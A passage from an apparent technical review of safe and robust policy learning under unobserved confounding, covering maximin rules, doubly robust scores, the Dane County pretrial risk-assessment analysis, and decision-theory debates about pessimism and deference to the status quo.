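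If hidden factors doubled every weight in an arm, the choice of policy should not change, and dividing by the arm's total weight ensures that it doesn't. Kallus and Zhou prove that if Λ is large enough and the policy class is not too complex, then with high probability the true regret against the baseline exceeds the estimated worst case by at most a term of order 1/√n. So if the class includes the baseline, the chosen policy does worse than the baseline by at most that term.

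### Why the bound is loose

Suppose that half of a large group of patients are old and half are young, and that half of each got the treatment. Every treated old patient scored 40 on a recovery scale, and every treated young patient scored 80. With Λ = 2, Kallus and Zhou's method can give the old patients a weight of 3 and the young a weight of 1.5. The estimated average under treatment is then

$$\frac{3\times 40+1.5\times 80}{3+1.5}\approx 53.3$$

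But half the patients in the records are old, and these weights imply that two thirds are. Hidden factors also can't change the score within either age group, because each patient had at least a one-in-three chance of treatment. If some old patients would have scored something other than 40 under treatment, a few of them would have been treated, and the records would include their scores. Treating everyone must therefore give exactly 60.

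The method requires the weights to average out correctly only over a whole treatment arm, but the true weights must do so within every type of patient. Without this stricter requirement, the worst case can distort the mix of patients, even though the data already determine that mix.

Papers describe this differently. Kallus and Zhou prove that their interval is sharp relative to their own set of weights. Hess and colleagues accept this claim for regret and object only that it does not extend to a policy's value. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* calls the bound on improvement loose, which the example above supports.

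Hess and colleagues point out that a single cut-off applies to the whole sample, so a small error in the estimated treatment probabilities can move the cut-off and change the weights of many cases at once. The guarantee also weakens unless the analyst estimates those probabilities very accurately, which rules out many machine-learning methods.

### Doubly robust scores

The newer methods use the ranking formula described earlier to find the worst case separately for each kind of patient, then average the results over the observed mix of patients. This gives the sharp bound, which is 60 in the example.

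The formula needs several ingredients from the data: the probability of treatment for each kind of case, the point at which to cut the ranking of outcomes, and the average outcomes on either side of the cut. Putting estimates of these straight into the formula carries their errors into the result. A doubly robust score adds a correction that cancels most of the damage. Its simplest form applies when there is no hidden confounding (Λ = 1):

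$$\phi_a = \hat m(a,X)+\frac{1\{A=a\}}{\hat e_a(X)}\{Y-\hat m(a,X)\}$$

Here m̂ is the estimated mean outcome and ê_a is the estimated probability of action a. The fraction is zero for cases that received an action other than a.

Suppose the true mean under treatment is 0.60 and the true probability of treatment is 0.5. If the analyst estimates the mean as 0.70 but has the probability right, the score still averages 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. If the mean is right and the probability is wrong, the correction averages zero and the score again averages 0.60. If both are wrong, say 0.70 and 0.4, the score averages 0.70 − (0.5/0.4) × 0.10 = 0.575. The wrong probability makes the weight 2.5 instead of 2, which is 25% too large. The error of 0.025 is the 0.10 error in the mean multiplied by that 25%.

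For larger values of Λ, the score has an extra term for the estimated cut-off, but errors still enter only through products and squares. The analyst can therefore use methods whose errors shrink slowly as the sample grows. With 10,000 cases, ordinary sampling error is of order 10,000^(−1/2) = 0.01, so errors in the ingredients need only be somewhat smaller than 10,000^(−1/4) = 0.1 for their squares to fall below 0.01. Random forests and similar methods can often achieve this. The analyst splits the sample into parts and scores each part with models fitted on the others, so that no model scores the cases it was fitted on. This is called cross-fitting.

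*Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability* considers policies for people who would take up an offer only if they got one. Double robustness in this setting still requires the model of who takes up the offer to be right, along with either the model of who received an offer or the model of outcomes. A wrong cut-off is less serious, because it makes the bound more cautious but still valid.

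The paper tests this on 500 simulated data sets of 2,000 cases each. The best available policy had a worst-case value of 2.884. When the outcome model was correct, a method based on that model alone fell short of this value by 0.017 on average. When the outcome model was wrong, that method's shortfall rose to 0.105, while the doubly robust method's was 0.033. The doubly robust method did slightly worse than the simpler one when all the main models were correct, with a shortfall of 0.036.

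Neither *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* nor Hess and colleagues build a confidence band into the choice of policy, so noise can still make their rules depart from the baseline. The theorem in Hess and colleagues guarantees an improvement only when the estimate of worst-case regret is negative by more than an error term, although they write that a negative estimate is enough.

Their regret formula is also limited because minimising it gives the same policy as the maximin value rule. The formula takes the difference between the baseline's best-case value and the new policy's worst-case value, and the baseline's best-case value is a constant. For the maximin gain rule, the scores that target the exact worst case are those in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*.

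### A comparison on simulated data

Hess and colleagues compared their estimator with Kallus and Zhou's method and with an ordinary doubly robust method that ignores hidden factors. They varied the true strength of confounding and set the limit correctly for the first two methods. The table shows the improvement over treating at random, averaged across ten runs.

| True limit Λ | Ordinary doubly robust | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
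|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

The robust methods perform slightly worse than methods that ignore confounding when it is weak. When confounding is strong, ignoring it removes nearly all of the benefit, and the newer estimator does several times better than Kallus and Zhou's. Results varied widely at the strongest confounding setting (0.30 ± 0.22).

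Part of that advantage probably comes from the difference in objectives rather than from better estimation. The newer method maximises worst-case value, whereas Kallus and Zhou's maximises the worst-case gain over a baseline, so its policy should move towards the baseline as Λ grows. A simulation in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* is more informative about the loose bound, because it includes a sharp version of the gain rule. As the assumed Λ increased, Kallus and Zhou's method abruptly stopped treating people, while the sharp gain rule gradually treated fewer.

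### Computing the policy

Once every case has a worst-case score for each action, the analyst looks for the policy with the highest total score. The right method depends on the policy class.

Exhaustive search is enough for a small class like the eight flag thresholds. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* also uses it for job-training rules with one cut-off for education and one for earnings, trying every pair of observed values and both directions for each cut-off.

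Scoring rules need integer programming. The flag's seven yes-or-no risk factors define at most 128 kinds of arrestee. An integer programme gives each kind a variable that is 1 if the rule flags it and 0 if not, and constraints tie these variables to the weights and the threshold. The solver can then discard large families of rules and still prove that its answer is the best. Ben-Michael and colleagues use the same approach for a grid of bail recommendations, with the constraint that the recommended risk level cannot fall as either of two risk scores rises.

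A policy tree applies a short series of tests, such as whether income is below some cut-off, and assigns an action at the end of each branch. Standard software finds the best shallow tree for a given set of scores. Shallow trees are easy for officials to read, and their low complexity keeps the sampling error small.

Analysts use gradient methods to fit neural networks and other policies with many parameters. The policy gives each case a probability of treatment, and the algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that most improves the estimated worst case. With Hess and colleagues' closed formula, the algorithm does not have to search for new worst-case weights after every adjustment.

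Gradient methods may stop at a policy that small adjustments can't improve, even though the class contains a better one. Hess and colleagues' bound on a policy's true value holds for every policy in the class at once, so it still applies to whichever policy the search returns.

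## What the rule has recommended in real applications

The most complete application is in Dane County, where Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for safe changes to every part of the risk assessment and found them only for the violence flag. Three other studies, on job training, preschool and hormone therapy, deal with unobserved confounding instead of a fixed rule. Their recommendations depend heavily on the baseline and the assumed strength of confounding.

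### The assessment and the trial

Besides the flag, the Public Safety Assessment includes two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk that the arrestee will fail to appear in court and one for the risk of any new crime. The scores and the flag come from published whole-number weights on eight risk factors, mostly to do with criminal history. Age is the only demographic factor.

Further rules turn these outputs into a bail recommendation. The main choice is between a signature bond, which releases the arrestee on a signed promise to return, and cash bail. A flag automatically leads to a recommendation of cash bail with maximum supervision, as do some serious charges. Otherwise, a grid of the two scores determines the recommendation.

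The trial involved one judge, who received the sheet in 948 of the 1,891 cases. To learn about a sheet with different scores, the researchers had to extrapolate, which required them to choose the policies to consider, the limits on how effects vary between arrestees, the confidence level, and the cost ratio u.

The cost ratio is the number of flags that would be as bad as one new violent offence. At a ratio of 10, a flag is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a violent offence by more than 10 percentage points. The reported results cover ratios from 1 to 15 or 20, mostly at 80% confidence.

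### A higher threshold for the flag

In the first analysis, the researchers kept the points system and compared the eight possible thresholds. They assumed a Lipschitz limit on how much the effect of the sheet could change from one point total to the next. They set this limit separately for flagged and unflagged arrestees by multiplying each group's largest jump between neighbouring totals by a factor C. The largest jump was 1.6 percentage points among unflagged arrestees and 43.3 percentage points, between totals of 5 and 6, among flagged arrestees.

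These two jumps largely determined which way the threshold could move. With C = 3, the effect of a sheet without a flag can change by at most 4.8 percentage points per point on the scale. The results for arrestees with 3 points therefore give a fairly narrow range for what would happen if the court stopped flagging those with 4. The corresponding limit for a sheet with a flag is 130 percentage points, which excludes almost nothing. The data could therefore support removing flags but could provide very little support for adding them.

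For cost ratios up to 7, the rule raised the threshold from 4 to at least 6 under every limit the researchers tried, including the loosest (C = 10). A threshold of 6 flags only arrestees with the highest total in the data and would cut the number of flags by 95%. At higher ratios, the threshold depends on C. With C = 3, it returns to 4 at a ratio of about 13. The *Supplemental Appendix to “Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation”* repeats this analysis at other confidence levels and finds the same general pattern.

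Such a large change was possible because the sheet seemed to bring so little benefit. For arrestees with 4 points or fewer, it had little effect on the judge's bail decisions or violent offences. At 5 points, it raised the share of arrestees given cash bail by more than 30 percentage points but did not meaningfully change violence. Violence fell only at 6 points, and that estimate comes from a small group, since a 95% cut means that only about one in 20 flagged arrestees had that total.

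### New weights for the flag

In the second analysis the threshold stayed at 4, but the weights on the flag's seven yes-or-no risk factors could be any whole numbers. The main version used an additive model for the effect of the sheet. The data include both flagged and unflagged arrestees with and without each factor. Under the additive assumption, an unlimited sample would therefore identify all the effects, so the only remaining uncertainty is sampling error.

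At a cost ratio of 1 the rule flags no one, because one flag can't prevent more than one offence. It flags more people as the ratio rises, and at 14 it matches the original rule. Between those ratios, it gives less weight than the original rule to prior violent convictions and to a violent current charge.

The rule recommends this change because it favors flags that prevent violence, and these are not necessarily the flags on the people most likely to commit it. If the judge would treat a high-risk arrestee the same way with or without a flag, the flag has a drawback and no benefit.

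The confidence band changed the results a lot when the flag could use all the risk factors in the assessment. Without the band, which allows for sampling error, the rule eventually flagged far more arrestees than the original as the cost ratio rose. When the band was included, the rule flagged fewer people at low ratios, then returned to the original flags at a lower ratio than it had with seven factors.

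The additive assumption is the weak point. If pairs of factors can have joint effects, some of those effects are unidentified, because certain pairs always trigger the flag. For example, a violent current charge and three or more prior violent convictions contribute 2 points each, so the court flags everyone who has both. When the researchers allowed for joint effects, they found no safe change at any reasonable confidence level once the cost ratio was above 1.

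Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested for joint effects. They found no evidence of them for unflagged arrestees (p = 0.75) but some evidence for flagged arrestees (p = 0.067). The test could only include pairs that occur in the data, so it couldn't check what would happen to the always-flagged pairs without a flag. They warn against reading too much into the new weights. The threshold result is less affected by this problem because it doesn't use the additive assumption, although it has its own untestable limit.

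### The parts that did not change

The two six-level scores stayed unchanged, mainly because of an identification problem. The additive model would need arrestees at all six levels for each value of each risk factor, but the scoring formulas make this impossible. For instance, the top level of the failure-to-appear score requires all 7 points, one of which comes from having a pending charge. Nobody without a pending charge can reach that level, so the data contain no information about its effect on them, and a larger trial using the same scoring sheet would not provide any.

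The supplemental appendix also reports results for a simpler version of each score with only two levels, low (1 to 3) and high (4 to 6). This removes much of the identification problem, but the rule still yielded no safe change at any confidence level above zero. The main obstacle was now sampling error in the estimates of how the effects varied between arrestees, which a larger trial could reduce.

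Both problems arose in the analysis of the bail grid. The analysis used the 1,544 cases in which the grid, rather than an automatic rule, produced the recommendation, and it required that a higher score never lead to a more lenient recommendation. Some of the full grid's seven risk levels occur at only one value of the new-crime score, and in the four-way version of the bail recommendation, "moderate" cash bail occurs at only one combination of scores. Neither the full grid nor the four-way version had enough variation to extrapolate from.

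Reducing the recommendation to a choice between signature bond and cash bail helped identify the effect of recommending cash bail, but only for part of the grid. The current rules never recommend a signature bond when either score is above 4, and never recommend cash bail when the failure-to-appear score is below 2 or the new-crime score is below 3. Under the additive model, this effect is identified in the remaining area, where the failure-to-appear score is 2 to 4 and the new-crime score is 3 or 4. However, only three arrestees with a new-crime score of 3 had a cash-bail recommendation.

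With point estimates alone, the rule extended cash bail across more of this middle area as it weighted a violent offence more heavily. Even a slight allowance for sampling error restored the original boundary, except when a violent offence counted as no worse than a cash-bail recommendation. The rule then recommended cash bail only for the most extreme scores.

On joint effects, the main paper reports no evidence against the additive model for the grid, but the appendix describes a p-value of 0.07 in the signature-bond group as weak evidence against it.

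### What a flag costs

All these results treat the recommendation itself as the source of harm, but a flag harms an arrestee mostly through what the judge does next. The researchers therefore ran another version that treated the judge's decision to set cash bail as the source of harm. They found no safe change to the flag unless they ignored sampling error altogether.

That version has two unknowns for each proposed change, the effect on violence and the effect on the judge's decisions, and the rule assumes the worst about both. The effects of the sheet were small in each case compared with the uncertainty. This seriously qualifies the headline result, because unnecessary detention is the main reason to want fewer flags, and the argument for fewer flags failed when the analysis used something closer to detention as the harm.

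The ratio is also hard to choose. Ben-Michael and colleagues say that the data support a more lenient flag even at ratios of 8 to 13. For comparison, they cite a 2022 survey by Stevenson and Mayson, in which half of the respondents equated being the victim of an assault with between 5 days and 6 months in detention. If the ratio compared an assault with a month of detention, these answers would put it between 1/6 and 6, well within the range where the rule changes the flag.

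However, being flagged is not equivalent to a month in jail, and the researchers acknowledge that a larger ratio may be more appropriate. As a hypothetical example, suppose that one flag in three leads to an extra month in jail, and that someone considers an assault as bad as six months in jail. That person should use a ratio of 18, at which the rule keeps the original flag.

Each analysis also considers only one component and one outcome. Changing the flag would also alter bail recommendations, and any of the scores could affect court attendance as well as crime. An analysis of the whole system would be more realistic, but Ben-Michael and colleagues doubt that these data could support one.

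### Job training

*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* applies both maximin criteria to 9,223 applicants in the US Job Training Partnership Act study. Eligibility for training was random, but about 23% of applicants did not follow their assignment, mostly eligible people who chose not to train. Those who trained may have been more motivated or had fewer health and childcare problems, so simply comparing their earnings with those of people who did not train could be misleading.

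The outcome was earnings over 30 months, less $1,216 for each person trained. The policies used one cut-off for years of education and one for previous earnings. The baseline for the maximin gain rule was to train nobody. As before, Λ limits how far hidden factors could have changed the odds of training.

| Limit Λ | Maximin value rule trains | Maximin gain rule trains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden confounding) | Over 7.5 years of education and earnings below $40,800 (nearly everyone) | The same people |
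| 2 | At least 10.5 years of education and earnings below $35,144 | Almost nobody |
| 2.5 or more | About 4.6% of applicants | Almost nobody |

The gain rule recommends training for almost no one once Λ reaches just 1.5, because from there upwards the lowest possible effect of training is negative for nearly every applicant. The value rule can still recommend training when the sign of the effect is unknown, but it also recommends it for fewer applicants as Λ rises. This is probably partly because only 44% of applicants trained, so more missing outcomes have to be filled in pessimistically for training than for no training.

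The paper presents the policy at Λ = 2 as a useful refinement of training nearly everyone, but its own calibration gave larger values. The comparison with the instrument's bounds, with a target of covering 80% of applicants, gave 2.5 for the gain rule and 4.5 for the value rule. At those values, the gain rule trains almost nobody and the value rule trains only about one applicant in 20, which the paper calls excessively conservative.

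The paper also reports a minimax regret policy, based on the instrument's bounds, that trains about 96% of applicants. The same trial can therefore support training almost everyone or almost no one, depending on the criterion and the assumptions the analyst accepts about hidden factors.

### Head Start

The second application in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* concerns Head Start, a US federal preschool programme for children from low-income families. The data cover 3,826 children, of whom 755 attended Head Start, 2,020 attended another preschool and 1,051 attended none. The outcome was a vocabulary test score. Hidden confounding is likely because parents who value early education may also do more at home, and because local administrators have some say over who gets a place.

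The researchers used the maximin value rule, extended to three actions. They had no instrument, so they calibrated Λ by leaving out one recorded characteristic at a time. Family income had the largest influence and set Λ at 3.6. The mother's score on an aptitude test had the next largest and would have given 2.55. The policy was a small decision tree that could use family income, the mother's test score, and the child's weight at birth and at preschool entry.

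If the analyst assumes no hidden confounding, the best tree assigns nobody to Head Start and assigns some poor families to other preschools, which charge tuition. At Λ = 3.6, the tree instead offers Head Start to a disadvantaged group and assigns no preschool to the majority. The recommendation to target this group was stable for values of Λ from 1.5 to 4, so it doesn't depend on the exact calibration.

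The paper describes the new policy as more sensible because it fits the programme's mission. That fit is reassuring, but it isn't evidence that the children would score higher, and there was no trial to check against. The paper also describes the lack of intervention for most children as conservative, but 73% of the children in the data attended some kind of preschool, so the policy would drastically change what families were doing. The options did not include leaving families to make their own choices, and the maximin value rule does not guarantee that its policy would do better than those choices.

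### Hormone therapy

Kallus and Zhou chose a case in which hidden confounding had already misled doctors. The Women's Health Initiative studied hormone replacement therapy in both an observational study and a randomised trial. The observational study suggested the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%. In the trial, heart disease was more common among treated women. The organisers ended the treatment early because its overall risks exceeded its benefits, and prescriptions later fell by 80%.

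Kallus and Zhou used the maximin gain rule, with treating nobody as the baseline, to learn policies from 48,458 observational records, then tested them on 13,594 trial participants. The outcome was systolic blood pressure, where lower is better. Because the therapy also relieves menopause symptoms, they subtracted an artificial bonus of 0.5 to 1.5 points from the outcome for each treated woman. They varied the bonus to see how the rule behaves when treatment is mostly harmful, mostly beneficial or somewhere in between.

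The table shows the gain over that baseline in the trial data for three bonus sizes. Kallus and Zhou report their limits as logarithms, which are converted here to the scale of Λ.

| Bonus for treatment | Λ = 1.05 | Λ = 1.20 | Λ = 1.28 | Λ = 7.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | −0.59 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.93 | −0.24 | +0.47 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| 1.50 | +0.37 | +0.30 | −0.09 | 0.00 |

With the smallest of these bonuses, treatment helped few women. The rule chose a harmful policy when it allowed for very little confounding and went back to treating nobody when it allowed for more. With a bonus of 0.93, the effect of treatment varied between women, and the rule beat the baseline when Λ was about 1.2. Policies in this middle range tended to treat younger women, which fits the clinical view that the therapy is riskier for older ones. With a bonus of 1.50, treatment was good for most women, so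 caution only reduced the benefit. A standard method that ignored confounding did harm at moderate bonuses but outperformed the cautious rule when the bonus was large.

These gains are small compared with the noise. Blood pressure varies by 15 points or more between patients, so a comparison of the two halves of the trial has a standard error of roughly a quarter of a point. The error is smaller for a policy that treats only some women, but differences of a few tenths could still be partly chance. The pattern across bonuses is more convincing than any single figure in the table.

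The useful range of Λ is also narrow. With the 0.93 bonus, the policy does harm at 1.05, helps at 1.20 and has lost its advantage by 1.28. Kallus and Zhou calibrated Λ by leaving out recorded characteristics and chose roughly 1.2, but they excluded strong predictors of treatment, such as age, from this calibration. The Head Start study set its limit using its strongest predictor, and doing the same here would probably have produced a larger Λ and a policy of treating almost nobody. The loose bound in Kallus and Zhou's method may also have made the rule return to the baseline at a smaller Λ than the assumptions required.

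### Why the rule moved or stayed

In all four studies, the size of the recommended change depended on how much the missing outcomes could differ from the observed ones. The violence flag was unusually well suited to a change because unflagged arrestees with 3 points were close to flagged arrestees with 4, the effect of the sheet varied little among the unflagged, and the flag had a downside but little visible benefit. The six-level scores had no suitable comparisons, and the bail grid had too few.

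The fallback policy differed across these applications, however. In Dane County it was the rule already in use. In the job-training study it was to train nobody, although 44% of the applicants had trained. For hormone therapy it was also no treatment, which turned out to be a sensible default in that case.

The evidence needed to go further also differs between applications. More cases under the existing rules would help with the middle of the bail grid and the two-level scores, but not with the six-level scores. For those, the court would have to vary the scores, perhaps by randomising between neighbouring levels in borderline cases. More records of the same kind would do little for job training or Head Start, where the main uncertainty is why people took part. An experiment that assigned participation directly would address that uncertainty if people complied. Of these studies, only the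 one on hormone therapy had a randomised trial for testing its recommendations.

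## How conservative the rule is, and whether that is justified

With the 0.15 limit, the maximin rule leaves group 1 untreated in the two-group example. Treatment could lower that group's share of good outcomes from 0.60 to 0.55 or raise it to as much as 0.85, so the rule gives up a possible gain of 0.25 to avoid a possible loss of 0.05. Ben-Michael and colleagues themselves call the criterion conservative, and under their optimality-gap theorem, the shortfall against the oracle policy can grow with the width of the model set.

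### One model decides

The rule's choice depends only on the bottom of the range. If group 1's highest possible mean under treatment were 1.00 instead of 0.85, the rule would still keep the baseline. If the lowest possible mean were 0.61 instead of 0.55, it would treat the group.

The maximin choice also doesn't depend on how plausible the worst model is. If a decision-maker thought every treated mean from 0.55 to 0.85 equally likely, treatment would help with probability five in six, and the average change would be a gain of 0.10. To prefer the baseline, this person would have to weigh a loss more than 25 times as heavily as a gain of the same size.

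The worst-case model that determines the rule's choice can even be an impossible one. In the example with convictions and pending charges, the court acts only on people with both. Ben-Michael and colleagues' version of the additive model sets no lower bound on outcomes, so the set includes models in which acting on anyone else has arbitrarily bad results. The worst-case value of extending the action is minus infinity, so the rule can only keep the action or withdraw it. Adding the obvious lower bound of 0 removes the impossible models, but the rule still doesn't extend the action to anyone in that example.

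### A theorem in which the data do not matter

Savage complained that maximin is too pessimistic. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) give a precise version of this complaint in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, where they prove that keeping the status quo regardless of the data is often maximin optimal.

In their set-up, a policy maker chooses the fraction a of a population that gets a new policy. Welfare is W(a,θ), where the state θ describes everything she does not know. W(0,θ) is welfare under the status quo, and U(θ) = W(1,θ) − W(0,θ) is the advantage of the new policy. Before choosing, she sees data Y, which are normally distributed with mean m(θ) and known variances. If two states have the same m(θ) but different U(θ), she cannot tell them apart, however much data she has.

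A decision rule d is a plan made in advance, which assigns a fraction d(Y) to every possible data set. The maximin plan has the highest expected welfare in its worst state:

$$\max_{d}\;\min_{\theta}\;E_\theta\big[W(d(Y),\theta)\big]$$

The theorem requires at least one state in which the new policy is no improvement. It also requires that

$$\min_{\theta} W(0,\theta) \;=\; \min_{\theta:\,U(\theta)\le 0} W(0,\theta)$$

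The condition requires the status quo's lowest possible welfare to be the same whether we consider all states or only those in which the new policy would not help. A vaccine could violate this condition. Suppose that in an epidemic, welfare is 50 without the vaccine and 60 with it, and that if there is no epidemic, welfare is 70 without it and 65 with it. The status quo does worst in the epidemic, which is when the vaccine helps, so the theorem does not apply. Vaccinating everyone has the higher worst-case welfare, 60 rather than 50.

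The proof is short. The expected welfare of any plan is

$$E_\theta\big[W(d(Y),\theta)\big] = W(0,\theta) + U(\theta)\,E_\theta[d(Y)]$$

In states where U(θ) is zero or negative, the last term can't be positive, so no plan does better than the status quo. Every plan's worst case is therefore at most the right-hand side of the condition. The worst case of always keeping the status quo is the left-hand side, and the condition makes the two sides equal.

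If welfare is measured as the gain over the status quo, W(0,θ) is zero in every state, so the condition always holds and the theorem applies to the maximin gain rule.

Montiel Olea and colleagues' main example is a country considering a policy that other countries have tried. In their numerical illustration, the policy's effect in this country can differ from its effect in the most similar country by at most 18.75, and the estimate for the similar country has a standard error of 3.9. If that estimate were 40, the effect in the new country would be at least 13 even if the estimate were two standard errors too high.

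The maximin plan still rejects the policy. Normally distributed sampling error can produce an estimate of 40 in any state, including states where the policy does slight harm. A plan that adopts the policy whenever the estimate is 40 or more therefore has an expected loss in its worst state, of less than one hundred-millionth of a unit. Never adopting the policy has no loss in any state, so it is the maximin plan.

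In other problems, maximin gives no guidance. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that if welfare under both the status quo and the new policy is unknown and could be arbitrarily bad, every decision rule is typically maximin. For example, if all patients might die under either of two treatments, every plan has a worst-case survival rate of zero.

We cannot reject the no-data plan as dominated, either. Montiel Olea and colleagues also prove that no plan in their setting is dominated if, over some range of true means, the data do not determine the sign of the effect. For each point in that range, the new policy helps in one state and harms in another, and both states produce the same data. To do at least as well as another plan in both states, a plan must adopt the policy exactly as often. With normal data, two plans that adopt it equally often throughout the range must be the same plan.

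### Before the data and after them

The maximin policies in earlier sections clearly do use data. In Dane County, for example, the rule raised the flag's threshold because the observed outcomes supported it. The difference is in the possibilities that the worst case covers. The theorem considers every state, including those that would probably have produced quite different data. The rule in this report considers only the models that still fit once the data are in. If μ stands for the observed means, and these are exact, it solves

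$$\max_{a}\;\min_{\theta:\,m(\theta)=\mu} W(a,\theta)$$

The two-group example with the 0.05 limit shows how much this matters. One plan never treats group 1, while the other treats it if group 2's treated mean minus 0.05 exceeds group 1's untreated mean. The table compares the two plans before any data are seen, and its last column uses a normal approximation.

| Plan for group 1 | Worst-case value | Worst-case gain, exact means | Worst-case gain, 100 people per group |
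|---|---|---|---|
| Never treat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat if the lower bound is high enough | 0 | 0 | about −0.006 |

Both worst-case values are zero because, before the data are observed, every outcome in both groups might be bad. The baseline's value is also unknown then, so the value and gain rules are not equivalent. They are equivalent only if the worst case is taken after the data have fixed the baseline's value.

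If the means are known exactly, the second plan never does worse than the first and sometimes does better, so a sensible decision-maker would choose it. With sampling error, however, the second plan has a small chance of treating group 1 by mistake, and never treating then ranks higher under the before-data gain criterion. The empirical safe policy avoids this result by allowing a stated probability α that its confidence band does not contain the true values.

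Waiting for the data is not enough by itself, because normally distributed data never strictly rule out any state. Grünwald and Halpern (2014) give an example in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*. With one choice of numbers, a signal has a 99% chance of appearing under one model and a 1% chance under another. Once it appears, the first model gives an event a 99% chance and the second gives it 1%. A decision-maker who updates both models but discards neither is left with a range from 1% to 99% for the event's probability, and the minimax prediction is a coin toss. To learn from noisy data, an after-data rule needs some way to exclude or discount models that fit badly, such as a confidence band.

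### What speaks for each order

Another of Grünwald and Halpern's examples shows an advantage of planning in advance. In medical terms, suppose two-thirds of patients need treatment B and the rest need treatment A. The doctor has a blood test, but nobody knows how its result relates to the right treatment. The best plan in advance is to ignore the test and give everyone B, which is wrong for one-third of patients.

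Now suppose the doctor waits for the result and then considers the worst case. Among patients with that result, the share who need B could be anything from 0 to 1. The minimax choice is to toss a coin, which is wrong half the time. The doctor knows in advance that either result will lead to this worse choice. Decision theorists call this time inconsistency.

Grünwald and Halpern explain why the best plan made before the test result can differ from the best choice made after it by comparing two games against a bookie. The bookie picks the probabilities before the result is known in the first game, but afterwards in the second, and so can use the result against the doctor. They prove that every after-data choice is also an optimal plan if the set of permitted distributions is rectangular, which here means that any permitted distribution of test results can be combined with any permitted probabilities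 after each result. The converse holds if, in addition, every result is possible under every model.

The main argument for the after-data order is that the decision-maker has the data. A hospital that has seen 70% of treated patients recover has little reason to choose a policy for a world in which almost none do. A practical argument is that exact before-data solutions usually require strong assumptions, such as normal data with a known variance (Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide, 2023, *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*).

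Their own method separates what the data can settle from what they can't. Call the identified quantities P, such as the average outcomes under the current policy, and let Θ₀(P) be the set of states that remain possible when P is known. The method first finds the worst-case loss of each action d for a given P:

$$R(d,P)=\max_{\theta\in\Theta_0(P)} \text{loss}(d,\theta,P)$$

It then averages R(d,P) over the remaining uncertainty about P, using a Bayesian posterior or bootstrap samples, and picks the action with the lowest average. It takes the worst case only over what more data of the same kind could not reveal. Christensen and colleagues justify treating the two kinds of uncertainty differently on the grounds that the prior on P stops mattering as data accumulate, while a prior on the unidentified part would influence the decision however large the sample became.

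If the loss is minus the gain over the baseline, this method gives an after-data maximin gain rule without a confidence band. In the two-group example, the rule treats group 1 when the expected lower bound on the gain is positive. With a flat prior, this is nearly the same as using the point estimates, so the rule makes more unjustified switches than the empirical safe policy but misses fewer improvements.

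Christensen and colleagues describe their criterion as a game in which nature picks the unidentified part after P and the data have been drawn. In *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) prefer to keep the original loss function and have nature choose before the data are drawn, though they study minimax regret instead of maximin. But when the data set is so large that identification is the only remaining problem, they too recommend plugging the estimates into the solution for known P. The case for letting nature choose after the data are drawn is therefore strongest when sampling error is small.

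### The charge of ultra-pessimism

Savage objected to comparing absolute payoffs, and the baseline version of maximin partly answers this objection. If all patients might die under either treatment, absolute maximin ranks the treatments equally, but a comparison with the baseline can still use the states in which the treatments differ. Taking the worst case after seeing the data answers another part of the objection, because strong evidence can then affect the choice. However, a single model in the set can still determine which policy is chosen.

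Grünwald and Halpern reply that minimax is less pessimistic than people think, because its solution often matches that of a Bayesian with a "maximum entropy" prior, which assumes as little as possible. This defense does not work in the two-group example. With the 0.15 limit, a Bayesian would keep the baseline only if group 1's expected treated mean were 0.60 or lower. Spreading belief evenly over the range gives an expected mean of 0.70, so a Bayesian with that prior would not keep the baseline.

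Manski makes a related complaint about the hypothesis tests used in medical trials. By convention, researchers allow a 5% chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better and a 10–20% chance of rejecting one that is better. Nothing in the theory of testing justifies these figures, and they take no account of how much patients lose from each mistake. The maximin gain rule is better in one respect, since it accounts for how large a loss from changing could be, but it gives no weight to the loss from failing to change.

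Montiel Olea and colleagues mention a debate about whether minimax regret can also be ultra-pessimistic. They conclude that the concern is more serious for maximin in problems that resemble real decisions.

### Where to draw the boundary

The other main objection is that the chosen policy depends on how wide the analyst makes the model set. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible, which is a reason to assume little. But a maximin decision-maker who assumes little will nearly always keep the baseline.

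Christensen and colleagues considered whether to introduce a job-training programme for young men in Germany, using 14 randomised trials from various countries. An earlier study had capped the difference in effects at 0.025 per unit of distance between populations, but no effect was compatible with all the estimates under that cap. They raised the cap to 0.25, which gave an estimated lower bound of −0.319 on the effect, so the maximin gain rule would reject the programme. A cap between these values would give a narrower range of possible effects and perhaps a different decision, but the trials can't establish which cap is right for Germany.

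Some critics would replace the set's sharp boundary with weights that fade gradually, which amounts to a Bayesian prior. Grünwald and Halpern reply that sharp boundaries are sometimes natural, such as when an event is known to be impossible. The limits 0 and 1 on a recovery rate are natural in this sense, but a cap on how quickly recovery rates change with age is not. Widening the set does not protect against a mechanism that nobody has thought of, since decision theory, as Manski notes, does not deal with "unknown unknowns".

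### Deference to the status quo

Keeping the baseline can also limit what the decision-maker learns. Manski, in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, argues that collective institutions often favour the status quo, and that this can prevent a society from learning the merits of innovations. The maximin gain rule also favours the status quo. If it leaves group 1 untreated this year, next year's data will again contain no treated outcomes from group 1, and the rule will again leave the group untreated.

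When the rule changes the baseline policy, it produces new evidence. In Ben-Michael and colleagues' simulation, lowering the treatment threshold from 10 to 4 would let an analyst observe treated outcomes at scores 4 to 9. Extrapolation to scores below 4 would then start from 4 instead of 10. The learning problem is worst where the rule makes no change, as with the six-level scores in Dane County.

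Manski's remedy is adaptive diversification, in which a planner gives each treatment to part of the population and adjusts the shares as results come in. He also studies how this could work when people decide by voting or by negotiation between two parties.

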